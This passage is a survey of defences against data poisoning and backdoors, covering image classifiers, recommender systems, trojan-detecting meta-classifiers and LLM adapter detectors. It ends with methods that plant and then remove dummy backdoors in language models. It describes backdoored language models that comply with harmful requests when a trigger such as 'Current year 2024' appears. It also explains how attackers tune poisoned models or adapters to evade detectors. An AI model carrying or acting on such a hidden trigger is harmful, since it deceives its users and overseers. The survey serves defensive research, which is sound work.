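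Much of this protection lies in the network's features, so it can persist through later ordinary training. When a developer retrained the last layer of a defended network on poisoned data without any defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of runs. Keeping the defence on during retraining reduced this to 10%. A company could therefore publish a defended base model that gives some protection to users who know nothing about poisoning.

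### Visible triggers and mixed images

Some backdoor attacks stamp a visible patch on the training images instead of changing every pixel slightly. Geiping and colleagues placed a four-by-four-pixel patch, either random coloured noise or a tiny Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The defender did not know the patch and trained on substitutes.

| Patches used in practice | Attack success rate, noise | Attack success rate, logo | Accuracy | Time |
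|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 92% | 17 min |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92% | 20 min |
| Noise optimised to do the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% | 92% | 6 hours |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91% | 17 min |

Training on noise protected the model much less against the logo than against noise. The optimised patches took 18 times as long as the random ones and gave almost no protection, perhaps because the defender optimised them for gradient matching but placed them at random. Pieces of ordinary images worked best and took no extra time, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

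The method in the last row was already known as CutMix. Developers use it and similar ways of mixing images to make classifiers more accurate, and Borgnia and colleagues proposed several of them as defences against poisoning in 2020. Geiping and colleagues argue that these are special cases of their own method. If the simulated attacker lays a faint copy of the target over each poison, no optimisation is required, so the attack amounts to blending pairs of images from the batch, a technique called mixup. If the attacker instead covers part of the image with a plain grey patch, the result is cutout, another standard technique.

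This explains why methods that take so little compute give some protection. The match is not exact, because Mixup and CutMix blend the labels as well as the images, whereas the procedure above keeps the original labels. The team also had to blend the labels in the patch test, because the pieces covered a quarter of each image.

### Choosing a limit in advance

The defender has to decide beforehand how large a change to prepare for. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the training images completely. In the main experiments, attackers could change each colour value of every pixel by up to 16, on a scale from 0 to 255.

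A high limit can reduce accuracy. When the team raised the limit in ordinary adversarial training from 8 to 16, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.0%, while the attack success rate stayed at 5%. A limit that is too low can leave the model vulnerable, because an attacker who uses larger changes can allow for the defender's alterations while creating the poisons. The team found this with ordinary adversarial training, but did not report a similar test of poison immunity. A limit on small changes to every pixel also doesn't cover patches, which change a few pixels completely, so the defender must train on patches separately.

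These experiments use attacks from 2021 or earlier, so they do not show how well the method works against later attacks on images. Some later evidence comes from recommender systems, where researchers have applied the same idea.

### Fake users in recommender systems

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories have liked. To poison such a system, an attacker registers fake users that rate the item the attacker wants to promote highly, and rate other items to look like real people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* that Amazon received a complaint in 2002 that its site recommended an unrelated book alongside a Christian classic, and found that malicious users had caused the recommendation.

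Four attacks recur in the tests below. In the random attack, the fake users pick items other than the target at random, and in the Bandwagon attack they pick popular ones. The DP and Rev attacks choose these items by optimisation. Rev involves the same two-level problem as the attacks on images, which is to find the fake users who will promote the target item most once the system has trained on them.

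The usual form of adversarial training for recommenders adds small disturbances to the model's parameters. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, objected that poisoning does not work this way, because a real attacker adds users. In their method, adversarial poisoning training, the defender adds users as well. Let D be the existing data, D′ the profiles of n added users and Θ the model's parameters. As the survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) writes it, the defender's problem is:

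choose Θ and D′ to minimise L(D ∪ D′ | Θ).

The defender estimates how each possible profile would affect the model's loss, adds the profiles that reduce it most, and trains on the enlarged data. The code for *Fight Fire with Fire* adds 50 users by default.

These users enter the system the way an attacker's would, but with the opposite aim. The survey explains that simulated malicious users can prepare a model for future attacks but do not necessarily undo the effect of malicious users already in the data, which helpful users can counterbalance. However, the defender chooses the helpful profiles using data that may already contain poison, so in principle these profiles could reinforce an attack that has already succeeded.

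Wu and colleagues tested the method with five attacks on four real datasets. It improved robustness significantly more than the alternatives, and in most cases it made recommendations for ordinary users more accurate. The researchers also proved that the method raises the upper bound on robustness to poisoning. A higher upper bound allows more robustness but does not guarantee it, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

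Tests of this kind can make a defence look better than it is if the attackers have prepared for an undefended system. GCoAttack, developed by Wang, Wu and colleagues, prepares for a defended one. In each round, the attacker adds a defence to its own copy of the recommender, then adjusts the fake users until they work against that copy. On three datasets, this did more damage than CoAttack, a version without the defence, which had itself outperformed earlier attacks. The defence was the team's own, in which three recommenders supply each other with extra ratings, so the result does not directly test adversarial poisoning training. It does suggest that defenders should train and test against attackers who have prepared for a defended system.

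### LoRec: from known fake users to unknown ones

Real datasets rarely record which users are fake, so researchers who train a detector for fake users usually assume that all existing users are genuine and add fake ones by hand. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) warns that these added users may not resemble real attackers. Detectors are also vulnerable to wrong labels. GraphRfi, a recommender with a built-in detector, had seemed to resist fake users. But in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022), Lai, Zhu and colleagues broke it with a new attack and traced the failure to the detector's need for clean labels.

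Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LoRec*, tried to defend against unknown attacks by adding a language model's general knowledge of fraud. LoRec is designed for sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the earlier ones. It uses a detector to adjust how much each user counts while the recommender trains, rather than to remove users.

1. Create fake users with the Bandwagon attack, a tenth as many as there are existing users, and label them fake. Label all existing users genuine, although some may not be.
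2. For each user, summarise the items in the history and the recommender's predictions at each point as a vector r. A small network turns r into a probability that the user is fake.
3. Give a language model from the Llama 2 family a text description of the user's items and ask how likely it is that the user is a fraudster. Convert its output into a vector l, and train the detector so that r points in a similar direction to l.
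4. At regular intervals, compare each user's probability with the average. Users above the average lose one point, and the others share the lost points equally.
5. Turn the points into weights. A user with a low weight has little influence on the recommender.

The fourth step limits the harm from occasional mistakes. Suppose everyone starts with 0 points and a weight of 1, and each check flags 200 of 1,000 users. Each flagged user loses a point, and each of the others gains a quarter of a point. After four checks, a user flagged every time has −4 points and a weight of 0.04, while a genuine user flagged once has −0.25 points and a weight of 0.88.

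Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested LoRec on Amazon video game reviews, with 61,521 users and fake accounts equal to 1% of that number. The table gives the share of genuine users who had a promoted item among their top 50 recommendations. Without an attack, the share was zero. LoRec and GraphRfi had trained on fake users from the Bandwagon attack but not from the other three attacks.

| Defence | Bandwagon | Random | DP | Rev |
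|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | 0.89% | 0.46% | 0.86% |
| Disturbing the parameters | 0.76% | 0.38% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| GraphRfi | 0.90% | 0.82% | 0.51% | 0.95% |
| Language model alone | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| LoRec | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The percentages are small because the targets were very unpopular items, but 0.9% is still about 550 people. LoRec reduced the effect of the unknown attacks by 78% to 92%, compared with 88% for the attack it had trained on. GraphRfi did slightly worse against DP and Rev than no defence at all. LoRec left the quality of ordinary recommendations almost unchanged on a dataset of news readers.

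The system still did better than the existing defences in the comparison when the team removed the language model. The language model helped more against DP than against Bandwagon, as one would expect if general knowledge matters most when the examples do not match the attack. Larger language models generally helped more than smaller ones.

The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the recommender's design or parameters. An attacker who knew about LoRec could run draft profiles through a similar language model and keep the ones it rates as believable. LoRec also needs a text description of every item and a language-model query for every user.

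### Vulnerability-aware training

The same team's second defence, *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is for ordinary collaborative filtering, where LoRec is hard to apply. It disturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users and items in the model, rather than simulating fake users, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Earlier methods of this type disturbed every user's embedding equally. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that an attack affects only a minority of users, and that the affected users change during training. When they checked ten times during training on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, most users were never affected and almost none were affected every time. Users whose behaviour the model already predicted well were at greatest risk. Their explanation is that a model that fits a user closely also learns the false connections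 that fake users create.

Vulnerability-aware training therefore gives these users more protection. In each round, the defender does the following.

1. Calculate the loss L_u for every user u, and the average loss L̄.
2. Set a limit on the disturbance for each user, equal to ρ g(L_u), where ρ is a constant and g is between 0 and 1.
3. Find the disturbance Δ within these limits that increases the loss most.
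4. Update the parameters Θ to reduce L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ), where λ sets the importance of the disturbed version.

The published formula for g is

g(L_u) = σ( L̄ / (L_u − L̄) ),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula seems to have the wrong sign. A well-fitted user with half the average loss gets g = σ(−2) = 0.12, and a badly fitted one with 1.5 times the average gets 0.88, the reverse of what the text describes. Putting a minus sign inside the brackets would swap the two values.

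The next table shows how often promoted items reached genuine users' top 50 on Gowalla with the LightGCN recommender. GraphRfi had trained on the random attack.

| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 0.64% | 0.23% | 0.72% |
| GraphRfi | 0.10% | 0.71% | 0.23% | 0.56% |
| Equal disturbances | 0.09% | 0.33% | 0.19% | 0.66% |
| Vulnerability-aware training | 0.09% | 0.26% | 0.14% | 0.46% |

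Across all their tests, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report an average reduction of 21.5% compared with the best existing defence. The improvement is fairly consistent, but much of the attack's effect remains. Against Rev, the rate of 0.46% is still nearly two-thirds of the rate without any defence.

Unlike with images, protection did not reduce the quality of recommendations. With matrix factorisation, a simpler recommender, the hit ratio for the top 20 recommendations on clean Gowalla data rose from 11.4% to 13.4%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, because a model that must cope with disturbed embeddings cannot depend on accidental details of a user's history. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) also shows mathematically that, in a simplified recommender, adversarial training can give a lower error than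 the same amount of ordinary training on both clean and poisoned data.

The team also let the DP attack adapt to the defence, again with matrix factorisation on Gowalla. Adapting helped the attacker very little. The promoted items reached 0.033% of users, compared with 0.028% when the attack did not adapt and 0.20% with no defence. They could not run the same test with Rev, the attack that had done best against the defence on LightGCN, because Rev depends too closely on the form of the recommender's loss.

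## Detecting poisoned models with a classifier trained on poisoned examples

The defences described so far act during training, so they cannot help someone who downloads a finished model. That person usually cannot see the training data either, but pseudo-attacks can still help to find out whether the model contains a backdoor. The defender trains many models for the same task, called shadow models, and plants backdoors in some of them. The defender then trains another classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell the poisoned models from the clean ones.

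*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. MNTD needs only the examined model's outputs, so it also works on models that a company offers online without releasing the parameters. The defender needs a small amount of clean data for the same task. In most of the experiments, the defender had 2% of the training set and the attacker had 50%.

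Shadow models trained on so little data are inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models reached 39.3% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for the clean models being examined. As in the meta-Stackelberg simulation, this inaccuracy does little harm because the defender never deploys the shadow models.

### Jumbo learning

The defender does not know which backdoor to look for, so it plants a different one in every poisoned shadow model. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. It creates a poisoned input x′ and its label y′ from a clean input x as follows:

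x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx), y′ = y_t

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, α is its transparency and y_t is the target label. Suppose a pixel under the mask has a brightness of 0.2 and the pattern has a brightness of 1 there. With α = 0, the pattern replaces the pixel, so the new brightness is 1. With α = 0.9, the new brightness is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is a much smaller change.

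For each poisoned shadow model of an image task, the defender draws these settings at random:

- **Shape and position:** the trigger covers the whole image with a probability of 20%. Otherwise it is a square, from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, in a random place.
- **Pattern:** every pixel of the trigger gets a random brightness.
- **Transparency:** α is between 0.8 and 0.95 for whole-image triggers. A quarter of the squares are opaque, and the rest have an α between 0.5 and 0.8.
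- **Target label:** all labels are equally likely.
- **Poisoning rate:** the defender adds poisoned copies of 5% to 50% of its training examples.

In sound recordings, the mask marks a stretch of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. In film reviews, the defender inserts one or two random words.

### Tuning the queries

The meta-classifier classifies a model by its outputs on ten fixed inputs, called queries. In a task with ten classes, each output consists of ten scores, so each model is described by 100 numbers. A small two-layer network turns these numbers into a single score for how likely the model is to be poisoned.

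Random queries reveal little, because a poisoned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. The defender therefore trains the queries together with the meta-classifier:

choose X and θ to minimise Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

X is the set of queries, Rᵢ(X) the outputs of shadow model i, and θ the meta-classifier's parameters. The label bᵢ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, and L is the loss. The queries start as random noise. At each step, the defender traces the loss back through the meta-classifier and the shadow models to the queries, and adjusts them to make poisoned and clean models easier to tell apart. This requires the shadow models' parameters, which the defender has, but not those of the examined model. Words cannot change gradually, so for text the defender tunes the vectors that represent them, and must be able to feed these vectors directly into the examined model.

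The detector needs a new set of shadow models for each task, and Xu and colleagues used 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned ones. On MNIST, each took about 12 seconds to train, so the preparation took around 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a model then took less than three milliseconds, compared with 27 seconds to 12 minutes for four earlier methods. The detector also worked well with 128 shadow models of each kind, which take less than an hour to train.

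### Results on known and unknown attacks

Researchers usually measure detection by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table compares jumbo learning with a version trained only on clean models.

| Attack | In the simulation? | MNIST, jumbo | MNIST, clean only | CIFAR-10, jumbo | CIFAR-10, clean only |
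|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | Yes | 99.77% | 61.63% | 91.95% | 63.99% |
| Faint whole-image pattern | Yes | 99.99% | 50% or less | 95.45% | 73.77% |
| All-to-all | No | 99.95% | 97.09% | 98.62% | 70.38% |
| Parameter attack | No | 99.99% | 50% or less | 98.87% | 50% or less |
| Latent attack | No | 99.07% | 98.83% | 92.78% | 50% or less |

In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign every image to the next class instead of to one target class. The parameter attack modifies a finished model without using its training data. The latent attack plants a backdoor that stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model. Jumbo learning detected all three about as well as the attacks it had trained on. It also detected attacks with larger triggers, such as an apple, a heart or a watermark, with AUCs of 97% to 100% on MNIST and 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10.

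These results are strong, but the held-out attacks still add a fixed pattern to the input. An apple-shaped trigger fits the sampling formula, with a larger mask than the defender had sampled. The formula does not cover triggers such as a style of writing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover every backdoor, and suggest adding new types to the simulation as they appear.

The detector's performance fell more when the model had an architecture not used in training. Xu and colleagues used six architectures for models that tell dogs from cats. They trained the detector on 64 shadow models of each of five architectures and tested it on models of the sixth. The AUC ranged from 81% to 90%. Training the shadow models on a different collection of images also lowered the AUC, from 92% to 83% for patches on CIFAR-10.

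The clean-only version works like the detectors trained on honest updates in federated learning, flagging any model that differs from the clean ones. It reached AUCs of 94% and nearly 100% on household electricity records but did no better than guessing on film reviews. Xu and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that nothing in clean-only training favours queries that expose a trigger. On MNIST, the queries tuned with poisoned examples concentrated on small local patterns, like most of the simulated triggers, while those tuned with clean examples alone looked more like whole digits.

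### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its queries can train a poisoned model to pass the test. In addition to its usual training loss, the attacker minimises the meta-classifier's score:

minimise L_train + λL_mal

L_mal is the score and λ sets its weight, which was 1 in the experiments. These models always evaded detection, with almost no loss of accuracy or backdoor success.

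As a countermeasure, Xu and colleagues proposed setting the meta-classifier's parameters at random and tuning only the queries, until the classifier separates the poisoned shadow models from the clean ones. An attacker who knows the method can build a similar detector, but its random parameters, and therefore its queries, will differ from the defender's. The defender can draw new parameters for each batch of models and reuse the same shadow models.

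Across nine combinations of task and attack, the randomised detector averaged an AUC of 96% against ordinary attackers and 89% against attackers who trained their models to evade a randomised detector of their own. The lowest result was 76%, for faint patterns on CIFAR-10. An attacker could also train against many random detectors at once, which would be a harder test.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested such detectors on a much larger scale. It started in 2020, and its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the US standards agency NIST trained clean and poisoned models for a task. Research teams built detectors using a labelled set of these models, and NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen.

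Many of these detectors examined a model's weights instead of its outputs. One team computed simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and measures of size, and trained a standard classifier on them. The classifier's AUC was 99% in two rounds on malware detection and 95% in a round on answering questions about a text. It was only 75% for models that locate objects in images, and 72% in a third malware round.

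Comparing weights directly is harder because a network's hidden neurons have no natural order. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the network behaves as before but its list of weights changes. Models with different random starting points therefore have weights that do not line up. Another team sorted the weights in each layer by value, which raised the AUC from 54% to 87% on one set of MNIST models and from 44% to 90% on a set of traffic-sign models. On clothing pictures, sorting gave an AUC above 95% with just 20 training models, and up to 99% when the trigger in the test differed from the one in training. But sorting discards information about position. It lowered the AUC from 100% to 80% on some models whose weights probably lined up already because they were fine-tuned from an existing network.

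Large networks were also harder to check. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, and its many weights give the detector more features to learn from, so the detector needs more examples. Building a varied collection of poisoned models was one of the most demanding parts of the approach.

The programme also tested how well detectors worked on other collections of models. NIST ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the others. Another team's submissions transferred more widely with each round, possibly because the team had seen more kinds of model. Moving from images to language required substantial new work.

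A test on language models showed that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of poisoned examples. In NIST's April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and poisoned models perfectly, but the round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 extra models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. This was a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than five percentage points. Still, an attacker can easily make a backdoor less reliable, and one that works occasionally may be enough if many people use the model.

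Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. It needs far more computation for each model it examines. They also found that clean models can accidentally learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. This makes the "clean" labels in a training set less certain.

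### Detectors for language-model adapters

Few defenders could train the 4,096 complete language models that MNTD would need at its usual setting. Adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, make the approach affordable. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction:

y = W₀x + BAx

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared dimension is the adapter's rank. For a W₀ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, they contain about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. Hugging Face, where people share adapters, had more than 10,000 of them by January 2024, and any of them could carry a backdoor.

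In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters and trained detectors on them. PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's B matrix by its A matrix, which gives a matrix of the same size whatever the rank, and stacks the results from all layers. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains more than a billion numbers. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, then classifies the adapter as clean or poisoned.

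PEFTGuard was right 98% to 100% of the time on attacks from its training set. MNTD was right only 51% of the time on adapters for following general instructions, which is no better than guessing. PEFTGuard also needed few examples. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

Unknown attacks were much harder to detect. The next table shows detection accuracy on adapters that sort news stories by topic, with four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, a rare word, a particular grammatical structure, and a biblical style of writing.

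| Training attacks | Tested on sentence | Tested on word | Tested on grammar | Tested on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Grammar | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| The three other attacks | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 95.0% |

A detector trained on one attack usually failed on the others, partly because its threshold for calling an adapter poisoned was wrong for them. The detector trained on fixed sentences had an accuracy of only 64% on the style attack, even though it ranked most poisoned adapters above clean ones (an AUC of 96.5%). A few labelled examples of the new attack could correct the threshold, but a defender wouldn't have these for an unknown attack.

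Training on three attacks worked far better, but Sun and colleagues also changed the method for these detectors. They used a loss that groups examples with the same label, and they averaged the parameters of three classifiers. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the greater variety of attacks.

A detector trained on LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three related types of adapter. On a fourth type, AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was zero, which means that it scored every poisoned adapter as less likely to be poisoned than every clean one. Its scores therefore separated the two groups perfectly, but in reverse order. A base model with matrices of a different size requires a new classifier.

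Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who trained their own copy of the detector and altered their adapters to evade it. Adding random noise never fooled the detector, but calculated changes did. With one setting, every altered adapter passed as clean and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%, while the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% to an average of 46%. Sun and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for the attacker, although the backdoor still works nearly half the time.

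### Smaller detectors in 2026

Later detectors use far fewer numbers. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe an adapter by 20 statistics from a single layer. Several of them depend on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. One is the share of the largest:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

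Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A backdoor is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so the team expected it to concentrate the adapter's effect in one direction.

For each of three model families, the team trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters, 50 of them clean. But the new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers as the training set, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the attackers did not try to evade detection. The most informative statistic also differed between families, so each needed its own detector. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 600 false alarms on a platform with 10,000 clean adapters.

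*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines models' internal activity rather than their weights. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into many separate features, and trains simple classifiers on the features from each backdoored model. Across models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, these classifiers did about as well as the best single feature.

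*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares inspecting weights with running the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 25 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor that worked every time. One weight statistic perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters in a calibration set, but it needs new calibration for every base model. Behavioural tests carried over to other base models more easily, provided the test prompts were close enough to the trigger. A backdoor trained on one RFC, a numbered internet standard, responded to any RFC reference but not to similar references to ISO or NIST documents.

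## Planting known backdoors in language models to remove unknown ones

A detector can warn people not to use a poisoned model, but it does not repair the model. A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly simply, by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and training the model to answer them normally. *Simulate and Eliminate*, a 2025 forerunner of the methods below, starts with this case and extends the approach to unknown triggers.

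In two newer defences, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to drop it, expecting any hidden backdoor to disappear as well. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Locphylax, which plants two backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses only one. Both methods change the model's parameters, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use them.

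### How Locphylax overwrites a hidden backdoor

In the first stage, the defender chooses two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and a harmless reply, "What can I say". It trains the model to give this reply whenever either trigger appears. If L(D) is the model's loss on a dataset D, the planting loss is

L_plant = L(D_clean) + L(D₁) + L(D₂),

where D_clean contains ordinary examples, and D₁ and D₂ contain prompts with the first and second trigger.

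The defender also pulls the two backdoors together inside the model. Let h be the activation of the model's last layer on a triggered prompt, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages of h for the two triggers. The clustering loss is

L_cluster = avg₁(‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²) + avg₂(‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²),

where avg₁ and avg₂ are averages over prompts with the first and second trigger. The defender minimises L_plant + αL_cluster. The constant α is a power of ten that brings the two terms to a similar size at the start. If they begin at 3 and 400, for example, α is 0.01 and the clustering term contributes 4.

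Neither loss involves the hidden trigger, but Lin and colleagues found that it also comes to produce the planted reply. They explain this as overwriting, in which the strong training signal for the new backdoors replaces the response to the old one. They say that some overwriting happens without the clustering loss but is incomplete, though they give no figures for the difference.

The second stage, recovery fine-tuning, replaces the planted reply with correct answers:

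L_recovery = L(D_clean) + L(D_trigger).

D_trigger contains triggered prompts with their correct answers. The defender has to use its own triggers because it does not know the hidden one.

One of the paper's examples is a film review that complains of "labored gags". A poisoned Llama model correctly called the review negative, but began its answer with "Aha" when the attacker's phrase "Current year 2024" was present. After the defender planted a known backdoor, the same prompt produced "What can I say?", although the defender had never trained on the attacker's phrase. After recovery, the answer was "Negative".

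Lin and colleagues support their explanation with two-dimensional maps of the model's activations. In the last layer, prompts with the hidden trigger lie close to prompts with the planted ones. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the last layer's activation determines the next word. Triggers that produce the same reply would lie close together there even if the model processed them differently in earlier layers.

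A test of attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to draw on, is more informative. The researchers disabled this selection in one head at a time and measured how much the attack success rate fell. The model in this test had acquired its backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Before planting, the hidden backdoor depended most on layers 5 and 11, where the average fall was 97%. After planting, the falls in these layers were only 22% and 20%, and the largest were 96% in layer 7 and 93% in layer 4. Planting had therefore changed how the model processed the hidden trigger, not just how it replied.

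### Results for Locphylax

The main tests used models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Lin and colleagues poisoned three models with three triggers each: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage of Shakespeare. Without a defence, every trigger worked at least 88% of the time. The table shows the average attack success rate over the three triggers after each defence.

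| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

In the distillation method, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the poisoned model to imitate the copy's attention. PDB also plants a defensive backdoor, but keeps it and uses its trigger to suppress the attacker's backdoor. Fine-Mixing blends the poisoned model's parameters with those of the original clean model, so the defender must have the clean model.

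Locphylax had little effect on ordinary performance. Average accuracy on clean reviews was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points higher than in the poisoned models. The average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by about half a point.

Locphylax also worked on backdoors that attackers had created in other ways. One attack edited a model's parameters to make it misclassify news stories, and two others used RLHF to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate was 8.25% or lower in these tests.

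Lin and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model first refuse a harmful request, then comply with it. Locphylax reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 0% on Mistral and from 100% to 0% on Qwen. But the test used only 26 examples, so the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. Among simpler methods, distillation and Fine-Mixing also reached 0% on Qwen, and fine-tuning on clean data reached 7.7%.

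Locphylax did worst against a trigger with no fixed words. The attacker rewrote harmful requests to follow a particular grammatical pattern, with an adverb such as "Maliciously" at the start. After Locphylax, this attack still worked 23% of the time on Llama, compared with 41% for a defence that adds protective examples to the prompt. Locphylax did much better against triggers made of fixed words or phrases.

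### Evidence that backdoors share mechanisms

Iwahana and colleagues began by measuring how similar different backdoors are inside a model. For each layer ℓ, they calculated the average change that a trigger t causes:

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over prompts x of [ h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x) ].

TAC stands for trigger-activated change, and h_ℓ is the layer's activation at the last token. The researchers compared two triggers by the cosine of the angle between their TACs, which is 1 when both triggers shift the activations in the same direction.

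All the backdoors in this comparison made the model comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were of three types: an inserted word or string, a writing style (biblical or Shakespearean), and a grammatical structure. For two triggers of the same type, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was between 0.8 and 1. For triggers of different types, it was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Backdoors with the same purpose usually produce similar answers, which could by itself explain why they cause similar changes inside the model. The researchers checked this in two ways, using two backdoors triggered by inserted strings. First, they looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced quite different answers. The changes inside the model were still similar on these prompts, but only four of 99 qualified. Second, they used GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that gets a model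 to comply with a harmful request without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three answers closely matched, the changes caused by the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by GCG.

Similar outputs therefore do not fully explain the resemblance between the two backdoors. However, the model in these tests learned both in the same training run, which may have led it to use one mechanism for both. The measurements do not show whether a backdoor that the defender adds later would resemble the hidden one as closely.

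### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

The defence itself has two phases. Suppose the defender is worried about a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

1. **Planting:** the defender adds its own trigger, "BadMagic", to 200 harmful requests, pairs them with harmful answers, and trains the model on them. It also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model does not become less safe in general.
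2. **Removal:** the defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

The method has no clustering loss. It also requires the defender to briefly create a model that complies with harmful requests when a known trigger is present. Locphylax avoids this because its planted reply is harmless.

A company that trains a model on outside data can mix the dummy examples into that data. The model then learns the hidden and dummy backdoors together, and the company runs the removal phase afterwards. Someone who downloads a finished model has to plant the dummy backdoor in a model that may already contain a hidden one. This takes an extra round of training, but the whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card for models of seven or eight billion parameters. The attacker also cannot see the dummy backdoor before releasing the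 model.

### Results for the dummy backdoor

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with a hidden backdoor of each of the three types. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained no typical refusal phrase. Before the removal phase, the hidden triggers worked between 52% and 94% of the time. Afterwards, they worked at most 3% of the time when the defender acted during training, and at most 7% when it acted later.

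The next table compares the method with other defences for a finished Llama model. Utility is helpfulness on ordinary prompts, scored from 0 to 10 by another language model.

| Defence | Inserted string | Shakespearean style | Grammatical structure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
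| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

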